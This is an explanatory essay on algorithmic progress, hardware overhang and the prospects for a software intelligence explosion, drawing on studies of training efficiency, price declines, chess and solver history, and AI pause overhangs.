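The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, much as Elo ratings link chess players who have never met. They then assumed that

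ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Without better methods, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9 times, as much compute to get the same improvement.

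The answer depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold saving a year and the Llama 3.1 models give 20-fold. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress at all, to 50. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether the saving was larger for bigger training runs. Some estimates for matching an ability that another model already has are higher still. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, argues for the figure in its title, although results for three of its levels of ability come to between 16- and 26-fold. (At any of the higher rates, a law that applies above a fixed amount of training compute would soon miss models as capable as those it first covered.)

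### Why do prices fall faster than compute?

The price of using AI has fallen faster than most estimates of the decline in training compute needed for a given performance. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with a new OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

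These figures are for running a finished model, while the sixfold estimate is for training one. Prices also depend on chip prices, competition and profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else offers.

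Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove these other influences. They found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then narrowed the analysis to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better methods cut the price about threefold a year.

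An earlier developer might not have been able to use even this headroom. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on the same online forum as the 60-fold estimate, attributes most of the reduction in the compute needed to run models to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model takes less compute to run, but somebody has to build the large one first. A developer who understood distillation in 2020 could not have distilled GPT-4, because it did not exist yet.

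Customers don't necessarily pay less, either. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about half in a year, far more slowly than in Roodman and Bye's study. One likely reason is that the index covers the whole market, including many models that aren't the cheapest option for any task. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate many more tokens before they answer. *The Price of Progress* also found that running the most capable models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

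| Source | Result held fixed | What falls | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | Training compute | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Quality of text prediction, 2012–2023 | Training compute | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Ability across 38 benchmarks | Training compute | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
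| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, 2024–2025 | Running compute, worked out from prices | 3-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score, since 2023 | Price of running | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Quality of the model, 2025–2026 | Posted price | 2.1-fold |

Only the first three rows measure how much better methods reduced the compute needed to create a model.

### Would the new methods have helped on smaller machines?

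Old hardware has an overhang only if there are methods that work on it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by retraining small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. They changed one component at a time, such as the function inside each unit or the rule for adjusting the weights, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

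Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate savings would make a modern model 21.7 times as efficient as the best kind from before 2017, but the measured gain from all the changes together was only 7.9-fold. Some inventions evidently solve the same problem, so a model that already has one gains less from the next. The total rises to about 76-fold after adding generous estimates from other research for better training text, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their weights for each token. That total for small models is still about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate for the same period.

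Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. Before 2017, the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer compares the tokens in a passage with one another directly. The researchers trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target for loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

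The efficiency gap between two designs can grow with compute. Suppose a new design needs 1,000 times more compute to halve its remaining error, and an old design needs 10,000 times more. If they start out equally efficient, the new design is 10 times as efficient after one halving and 100 times after two. Somebody with a small computer would never see most of that advantage. The transformer is this kind of scale-dependent improvement, like better pruning in chess.

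The second large gain came from correcting how developers divided compute between bigger models and more text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any increase in compute for bigger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that weights and training tokens should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. Under the later rule, OpenAI could have used the same compute to train a better model less than a third as large, with about 51 billion weights and a trillion tokens, and it would have needed less compute to run. The saving grows with scale, because the two rules roughly agree for small models and diverge for larger ones.

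By extrapolation, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed for a large 2023 training run (about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP) by a factor of 352. Correcting the balance of weights and text cuts it a further 3.7 times, and all the improvements that work equally well at any size cut it a further 2.6 times, for a total factor of about 3,360. The savings from the first two changes depend on the size of the run, and they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving over the decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give.

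The figure of 352 is much less certain than the small-scale results. A model with 29 million weights takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train at 20 tokens per weight, so the researchers extended their trend over about five orders of magnitude. They report that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the trends is 25% larger or smaller than they measured. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and the field took years to find the best settings for large transformers, so better settings might also improve the LSTM's results. The study leaves out everything invented after 2023.

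The yearly rate of improvement also depends on which method is used for comparison. If a company trains the same modern transformer every year, only bigger, its method seems to become 63% more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, because the gap widens with size, but its efficiency doesn't change compared with an ordinary transformer. Part of what earlier studies recorded as a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be the effect of bigger budgets on one or two old ones.

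*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a simple model of the extreme case, in which better algorithms improve an AI system only up to a limit set by its training compute. Beyond that limit, a new algorithm has no further effect until somebody builds more hardware. Today's chips would then hold no headroom for methods of that kind. However, the experiments on small models did find savings.

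### Better text for the same machines

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a larger gain at small scale by examining the text that models learn from. They took a publicly documented training method and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different pairings of method and text. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that size, the best recent text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the best recent method reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57-fold a year, which is again well below the product of the two separate factors.

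This is some of the best evidence of unused headroom on modest machines. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Most later collections are selections from the same archive of the public web, and the best ones use a small program trained to recognise the pages that improve a model most. Most of the pages were already there, and sorting them takes little compute compared with training a large model. In this respect better filtering resembles Gomory's cuts, which anyone could have tried earlier. But researchers had to train many models to learn which pages help, and somebody in 2019 might reasonably have expected more text to matter more than better text.

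Patel and Han measured success by scores on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, so the factor of 12 might be quite different for programming or mathematics. They also suspect that careful data selection helps large models less. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad pages, but a large one can absorb nearly everything, and strict filtering would leave it with too little training data. They think research on network design mattered mainly because it kept very large training runs from failing, which a test on small models can't detect.

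### How much compute did the discoveries take?

A method that works on a small machine may have taken a big one to discover. Barnett's 2025 study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each. About half would still have been possible under a cap set at either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips. Among the innovations that took substantial resources, the compute required doubled each year.

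A count like this gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues found that a few inventions account for nearly all the gain. The two largest have very different histories. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer put the training compute of its smaller model at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that model translated English into German better than any earlier published system. One GTX 580, the 2010 gaming card used to train AlexNet, could have done that calculation in about two and a half months. The inventors' eight newer GPUs took twelve hours, so they could try well over a hundred designs in the time the older card would have needed for one. Judging by speed alone, the transformer came more than six years after a card that could have trained it, but for much of that time no one had enough computing power to experiment freely.

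Correcting the balance between weights and text took far more compute. DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion weights. OpenAI's earlier advice was wrong partly because its researchers relied on models that were too small. They also left some of the weights out of their count and used an unsuitable schedule for the early part of training. A careful group could perhaps have found the right answer with less compute.

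Gundlach and colleagues conclude from this more generally that an invention whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, and that one that does slightly worse there might still outperform the alternatives on a large machine. Researchers without large machines would discard it. Barnett's list can't include these discarded methods, because it starts from innovations that ended up in successful models.

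### A race on eight GPUs

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows how far methods can improve when the hardware stays the same. Entrants train a language model on eight H100s until its loss on a fixed collection of web text matches that of Karpathy's re-creation of the smallest GPT-2. Karpathy's program took 45 minutes on these chips in May 2024. By January 2025 the record was below three minutes, and it has fallen further since.

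A fifteenfold gain in eight months equals almost six years of hardware progress at one doubling every eighteen months. Some of it came from using the chips more fully, which shortens the run without reducing the amount of calculation. But an H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second with the 16-bit numbers usual in training, so eight of them can perform at most 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in three minutes. The original run took about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The amount of calculation therefore fell at least about fivefold, with no change in the text.

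This is more than Patel and Han found for six years of published methods at a similar size. The most likely explanation is that contestants tune everything for one target, while a published method has to work for many models. The starting program was also simple, and adjusting its settings and adding a known way of encoding word order cut the time to about 31 minutes. The gains from such intensive tuning are also headroom, but a developer who has to get a very large model right in one attempt can't get them as easily.

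Some of the gains did carry over to large models. Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights, was discovered on eight GPUs in the 2024 contest. It later helped the Chinese company Moonshot train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, on a machine with thousands of GPUs.

A single GTX 580, a gaming card from 2010, could perform the record run's 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in about a month. Judged by speed alone, it could have trained the smallest GPT-2 nine years before OpenAI did. The model would have written poorly, and training would have taken longer than a month because some of the contest's techniques depend on features the card lacks. Still, the card is a much smaller machine than the ones in the earlier estimates for GPT-2.

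### Getting more from models that already existed

All the training figures so far are for pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have also found ways to get much better answers from a model after that stage. These methods come closest to a pure overhang, because the trained model already exists and only how it is used changes.

Step-by-step prompting is the simplest method. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can do only a little work on an answer it has to give immediately. If it writes out the intermediate steps first, it does more calculation in total and can use each result in the next step. In May 2022, researchers from the University of Tokyo and Google added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems for a version of GPT-3. The model's share of correct answers on one set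 of problems rose from 18% to 79%.

Another Google group had published a form of the method in January 2022, using worked examples in the prompt. The group found little or no benefit in models with fewer than about 100 billion weights. GPT-3, which appeared in mid-2020, was the first well-known model above that size, so the lag was about a year and a half. The method would probably have looked useless on the models of 2019.

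In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a piece of code. A program checks them, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model of this type, in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

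Much of that improvement came from further training of an older pretrained model. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*, an article in an industry newsletter, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's progress came entirely from work done after pretraining. GPT-4o had been public for only four months when o1-preview appeared, but GPT-4, an earlier model of broadly similar ability, had been available for a year and a half. If GPT-4 would have responded as well to the same training, the opportunity went unused for roughly that year and a half.

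Some of this gain required more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but these models cost considerably more to run. SemiAnalysis attributes the later gains to rapid growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning. The first gains came from using existing models better, but later ones increasingly required new hardware.

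### From data centres to home computers

The best open-weight models that can run on a consumer GPU are a year or less behind the best models anywhere, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The finding holds on several measures, including tests of scientific knowledge and a ranking based on users' preferences. Developers often tune small models to do well on benchmarks, so the gap may be longer in everyday use.

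This makes it possible to repeat the chess experiment with a language model. A recent model with 30 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes. Nvidia has sold gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory since 2020. Such a card can read all the weights about 60 times a second, so it can generate at most about 60 tokens a second. A home computer in 2020 could therefore have run a model far better than GPT-3, that year's best, which needs 350 gigabytes in its usual 16-bit form.

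Developers now train small models on far more text than the 20 tokens per weight that makes the best use of training compute, because small models cost less to run. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost nine times the total for GPT-3. Summit, the fastest supercomputer of 2018, would have needed more than eight months at its Linpack speed. So although the gaming card's capacity to run such a model went unused for years, hardly anyone in 2020 could have afforded to train one.

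## Do the cases suggest a sudden jump when the right method arrives?

Anyone who can afford to train a large AI model can also afford to run a great many copies of it. This is the basis of an argument that AI progress could jump suddenly:

1. Existing computers are powerful enough to run an AI system that does the work of a skilled person, such as an AI researcher.
2. Only a method is missing, and one day somebody finds it.
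3. The new system runs cheaply on existing hardware.
4. Its owners can immediately run a huge number of copies, or fewer copies at very high speed.

The historical cases support fairly well the claim that hardware was waiting for methods, since ordinary computers could have played chess or planned production far better than they did with better methods. The cases give much less support to the idea that finding one method brings all the unused capacity into use at once.

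### How many copies could one developer run?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, makes a convenient example because its developer published the necessary figures. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, and it learned from 33 trillion tokens. Training takes about six FLOP per active weight for each token, and running takes about two:

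training compute = 6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

running compute = 2 × 49 × 10⁹ ≈ 9.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

The training compute would therefore be enough to generate 99 trillion tokens, or three for every token the model learned from. The number of weights cancels out, so the ratio is the same for models of any size.

The number of copies also depends on how long training took and how fast each copy writes. Suppose that training took 90 days and that a copy produces ten words a second, or about 13 tokens. Then

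copies = 99 × 10¹² / (90 × 86,400 × 13) ≈ 980,000

This assumes that chips work as efficiently when they run a model as when they train one, which they usually don't. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips running models achieve 5% to 30% of their peak speed. If the chips reached 40% of peak speed in training but reach 10% when running the model, the number of copies falls to about 240,000.

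In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a set of AI research tasks to estimate that a researcher's working day is equivalent to 500,000 tokens, with a possible error of a factor of ten either way. A copy running day and night produces about 1.1 million tokens a day, so 240,000 copies would do the work of roughly half a million researchers, with a range of about 50,000 to 5 million.

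A large company has much more hardware than one training run needs. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Epoch AI estimates about 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Its other method, dividing OpenAI's running compute by an estimate of the human brain's computing power, gives only about 100,000. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The same compute could run more copies at a lower speed.

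All these estimates assume that a system as good as a human expert would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns that this may be wrong at first, because an early system might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people.

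Today's AI hardware is also already in use. Most of the world's AI compute probably belongs to organisations other than the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. A developer who wanted a million automated researchers would have to take chips away from paying customers, which is possible but a bigger decision than running a better chess program on a PC someone already owns.

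### Did chess programs ever jump?

The comparison with Fritz, the champion program of 1995, suggests that later software could have matched its play with about a fiftieth of the compute. If one discovery had produced that gain, chess ratings should show a sudden rise.

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the Swedish rating list, using the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The researchers assumed that ratings normally rise in a straight line, and measured any sudden rise in years of normal progress. They found no jump of ten years or more. The most notable was a four-year jump in 2008, which had two causes. The Swedish testers moved some programs to a much faster computer at the same time as a new version of the program Rybka took first place. The average program on the list gained 120 points, presumably from the hardware. But two other lists, whose hardware had not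 changed, also showed large jumps, so Rybka itself had improved too.

Ten years is a demanding threshold. Around Kasparov's level, each doubling of compute is worth about 105 points, so a fiftyfold gain in efficiency would add about 590. Hyatt's figures for Crafty imply that hardware and software together added about 77 points a year. If all the headroom had come out in a single year, it would have been worth about eight years of progress and would still have fallen below the threshold. The better evidence is that nothing larger than the four-year jump stood out. (The ratings come from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts did not check them. They also stop before Stockfish began to use a neural network.)

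Progress was smooth because the headroom consisted of many small improvements. A factor of 50 over two decades is a gain of about 20% a year. Even the 631 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 average only 63 per version, and each version combined many changes that the developers had tested separately. Someone who had discovered the best pruning rule in 1995 would have had a somewhat better program, but would still have needed all the other improvements to match the programs of 2016.

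### Jumps in other fields

Planning software did jump suddenly in 1998, when one version of CPLEX drew on the backlog of published theory and ran more than ten times as fast as the version before it. By Bixby's measurements, the other versions from 1991 to 2007 brought an average speedup of about 1.7-fold a year. The tenfold gain therefore equaled a little over four years of ordinary software progress, about the same as the chess jump of 2008. Customers were also buying faster machines, and the gain equaled little more than two years of software and hardware progress combined. The change was still dramatic for a company whose problem had taken ten hours to solve and now took about one.

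Gains came faster in the NanoGPT contest. Contestants reduced the computation needed for a small language model by more in eight months than published methods had in six years. Many people were working on one narrow target, and each attempt took only minutes. Automated researchers would have similar conditions when running small experiments.

Sometimes the trained model already exists and only a way of using it is missing. Asking a version of GPT-3 to think step by step more than quadrupled its score on one set of arithmetic problems. This is the best example of a sudden jump from a single idea, but it only applied to certain kinds of problem. On a broad index of abilities, the arrival of reasoning models looks more like a speedup than a jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

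AlexNet's eleven-point lead in 2012 was also sudden, but the ImageNet contest had begun only in 2010, so there was little record of normal yearly gains to compare it with. Even a great discovery may not let existing computers do more. The SAT algorithm that AI systems found in October 2026, for example, doesn't help them solve any practical problem faster.

### Does the first version run cheaply?

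The first system to reach a result often costs far more than later ones. IBM built one Deep Blue, and nobody could have run a thousand copies in 1997. Home computers caught up about nine years later, by hippke's estimate. By contrast, anyone with two gaming cards could run AlexNet.

Recent AI models fall in between. The first reasoning models cost much more to run than the models they were built on, but prices now fall much faster than they did for chess computers. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured, a system that costs a thousand times too much will become affordable in under three years. An expensive first version would delay the running of many copies, but probably not by a decade.

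### Could automated researchers find the headroom quickly?

Forethought considers what would happen if an AI system could do all the work of AI research and a great many copies of it searched for ordinary improvements while the hardware stayed the same. The argument doesn't depend on a single missing method, because better software would let the same chips run more or better researchers, who would then improve the software further. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion if each round of improvement comes faster than the one before.

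In a simple version, one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only when the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

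Forethought measures this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table gives Forethought's central estimates, which come from work by Epoch AI, and what each would imply if the programs in that field could do their own research.

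| Field | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Learning by reward, from less data | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

So progress in chess would slow down, while progress in SAT solving would accelerate. These figures are rough. The one for image recognition could plausibly range from 0.8 to 2.4, and Forethought considers the others less relevant to modern AI. The figures also depend on how researchers count effort. A field can have a high r because its methods improved quickly or because its research community hardly grew.

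Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, use more recent estimates with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If software efficiency now doubles every four and a half months, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. That calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data.

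### Experiments need chips too

The main objection is that a researcher with an idea still has to test it. Testing a change to Stockfish over 10,000 games would take one computer seven months, or a thousand computers five hours. A million brilliant programmers sharing those thousand computers could test only about five changes a day this way.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that about two thirds of spending on AI research goes to compute. In a standard economic model, this means doubling the number of researchers without adding chips increases total research input by only 26%. All the paper's estimates of r then fall to a third of their original value, below 1.

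*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 note from Forethought, examines another version of the objection. It uses a formula in which neither input can fully replace the other:

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. The weights of one half are illustrative. A negative ρ means that a shortage of one input limits how much the other can contribute. With ρ = −0.2, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows and compute stays at 1, so output approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress at most about thirtyfold, which would still fit a year's progress into about twelve days.

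Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour replaces compute, using data on four leading developers from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two replace each other fairly easily, but they don't if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Automated researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before running anything, and stop a test as soon as the answer is clear. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. In the Stockfish example, the million programmers would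 spend most of their time deciding which five changes to test, or would test with much faster games.

### Improvements that appear only at scale

Small tests are a poor guide to methods whose advantage grows with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that this weakens the case for an explosion. If much of the measured progress came from using a few scale-dependent methods on increasingly large machines, researchers on fixed hardware could not repeat it. The essay cites someone who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, who said many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Its writer guesses that software now improves about tenfold a year, which would raise r. He still leans against an explosion, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement within a year at about 15%.

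Forethought had already allowed for some of this. Its best guess for r was between 1 and 4, but it lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, partly because researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale. They can't do that if the scale stops growing.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small. In an invented example, a method saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Anyone who compares models across that whole range will credit new ideas with much of the gain that came from scaling. But over a few months a company might only double its compute, which in this example increases the saving by about 8%. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress over periods that short, and asks them to publish the data that would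 settle the question.

Some recent evidence supports Davidson's side. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. McCandlish expects AI that does algorithm research to speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much. But developers can run many experiments that use a lot of compute before a modest final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Progress could therefore still require more chips even if models don't get larger.

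### What chess and solvers can't tell us

The older cases offer some support to both sides. People who expect an explosion can point to Gomory's long-neglected cuts. A million automated researchers could test every neglected paper in a field, much as CPLEX's developers did on a small scale. Sceptics can point to the low r for chess, the tens of thousands of games played for each small improvement, and the pruning methods that help little on a slow machine.

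No program in these cases did research on itself. A better version of Stockfish didn't write the next version, and solving a factory's schedule faster didn't produce a better solver. A few people found the improvements, often in their spare time. The smooth rise in chess ratings partly reflects the steady pace of their work, so it is weak evidence about what a much larger and faster workforce would do.

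The cases are better evidence about the size of the steps than about how quickly they would follow one another. If automated researchers worked thirty times as fast, the two decades of progress between Fritz and Stockfish 8 would take eight months. Chess programs would still improve by a few rating points at a time, but the progress would look like a jump to anyone who checked once a year.

Faster research could also come in short bursts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the work and is then held back by another part that it can't improve. If a training run splits its compute evenly between two processes, eliminating all the compute used by one would only double the run's efficiency. Some improvements also have a low limit. A program that already uses half a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using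 the rest.

AI systems have begun to do research on AI, so the feedback that was missing from chess now exists. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that progress would start to accelerate by itself if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. It estimates that the gain in productivity per point has been roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, and that figure has been rising.

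## Would a pause in AI development build up an overhang?

If AI systems are starting to speed up AI research, governments could respond by halting it temporarily. One of the main objections is the pause overhang. If chips kept improving and companies kept buying them for data centres during a two-year ban, developers might catch up within months of its end to about where they would have been without it. Everyone else would then have only those months to adapt, instead of two years. Safety researchers would have spent the ban studying old models and would have little time with the new ones.

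OpenAI made a related argument in February 2023, in its published plans for AI that is generally smarter than people. It preferred such AI to arrive early, partly because less spare compute would have built up by then and progress afterwards would be more gradual. A month later, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Opponents of a pause could use OpenAI's reasoning against it.

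According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a LessWrong reply to the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, Leicht thinks that AI development is going fairly well, partly because there is little spare compute at present, and that a restart after a pause would probably begin from a worse position. The reply argues that spare compute hardly matters, because fully automating AI research will speed it up far more.

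### Has this happened to other technologies?

In the 2023 survey for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked elsewhere for the same pattern of steady progress, a halt, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. He searched several hundred graphs from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries. He counted a halt only if something outside the technology caused it, such as a war or a law. Something the technology depended on, such as engines or steel, also had to keep improving during the halt.

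Land speed records came closest to showing an overhang. They rose until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Apart from a new record in 1947, there was little progress until 1963. Meanwhile engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, though private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car first broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years but still fell slightly short of the old trend. Then progress stopped again. Even the most expensive record cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, and Heninger suspects someone would have put a jet engine in a car sooner if the record had mattered more.

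Optical cable capacity stalled for technical reasons and then shot back up to its old trend, though on a graph this looks even more like an overhang. Each earlier generation of cable had needed one major change, while the delayed one needed three to work together. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, whenever physicists found a new design.

The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more productive. If better production methods had accumulated during the ban, alcohol should have been much cheaper afterwards. Heninger found no usable price data, but people drank less after the ban than before it. Nuclear power could also have an overhang, but people don't expect one. Building costs fell in the 1960s until tighter regulation reversed the trend. If the old trend had continued, nuclear power would now be about a million times cheaper than it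 is, yet even its supporters expect looser rules to cut costs only tenfold.

Readers of the survey suggested navies as another case. A treaty between the world wars largely stopped countries from building new battleships until 1936, while aircraft and engines kept improving. The tonnage of the US Navy then grew almost sixfold from 1940 to 1945. Heninger found something like an overhang in the American figures and perhaps the Italian ones, but not in those of the other great powers. Some of the data were also wrong by a factor of ten. Countries build warships when they expect to fight, so a rise in tonnage mostly reflects higher spending.

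Heninger concludes that an overhang after an AI pause is plausible but should not be the default expectation. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and a conference the next year replaced the ban with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people and reduces demand for the technology's inputs.

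These reasons are more persuasive than the lack of examples. Several hundred graphs may contain very few real tests, because a war or a law rarely stops a technology while its inputs keep improving. Heninger doesn't say how many such cases there were. If there were three, and each had an even chance of producing rapid catch-up, the chance of finding none would be one in eight. Most inputs also improve too slowly for catch-up to be visible on a graph. If an engine gets 5% better each year, a two-year halt builds up a gain of about 10%, whereas the compute of a leading AI developer grows several-fold in that time.

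The closest precedent in computing is probably the neglect of neural networks, though it would not qualify for the survey because nobody banned them. Most researchers ignored neural networks while video game players paid for better GPUs. When a few groups finally trained large networks on those chips, they broke records within about three years. As with jet engines, the hardware kept improving because other customers wanted it.

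### Would anyone keep buying the chips?

Racing cars were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so a halt in racing did not slow engine development. AI developers, by contrast, are among the main customers for advanced chips. In a comment on the LessWrong reply, Leicht expects a pause to badly hurt their finances, because investors are paying for growth. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, goes further and predicts an AI winter, a long slump in funding, after which progress would depend on Moore's law alone.

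Investment can fall without a pause. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) describe a market crash in November that wiped out about $3 trillion, and they attribute it largely to doubts about revenue. In October the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it.

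On the other hand, AI companies need chips for their customers as well as for training. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, points out that customer demand is growing rapidly and that companies must secure infrastructure for it while paying for research. A slowdown would ease the strain on their budgets.

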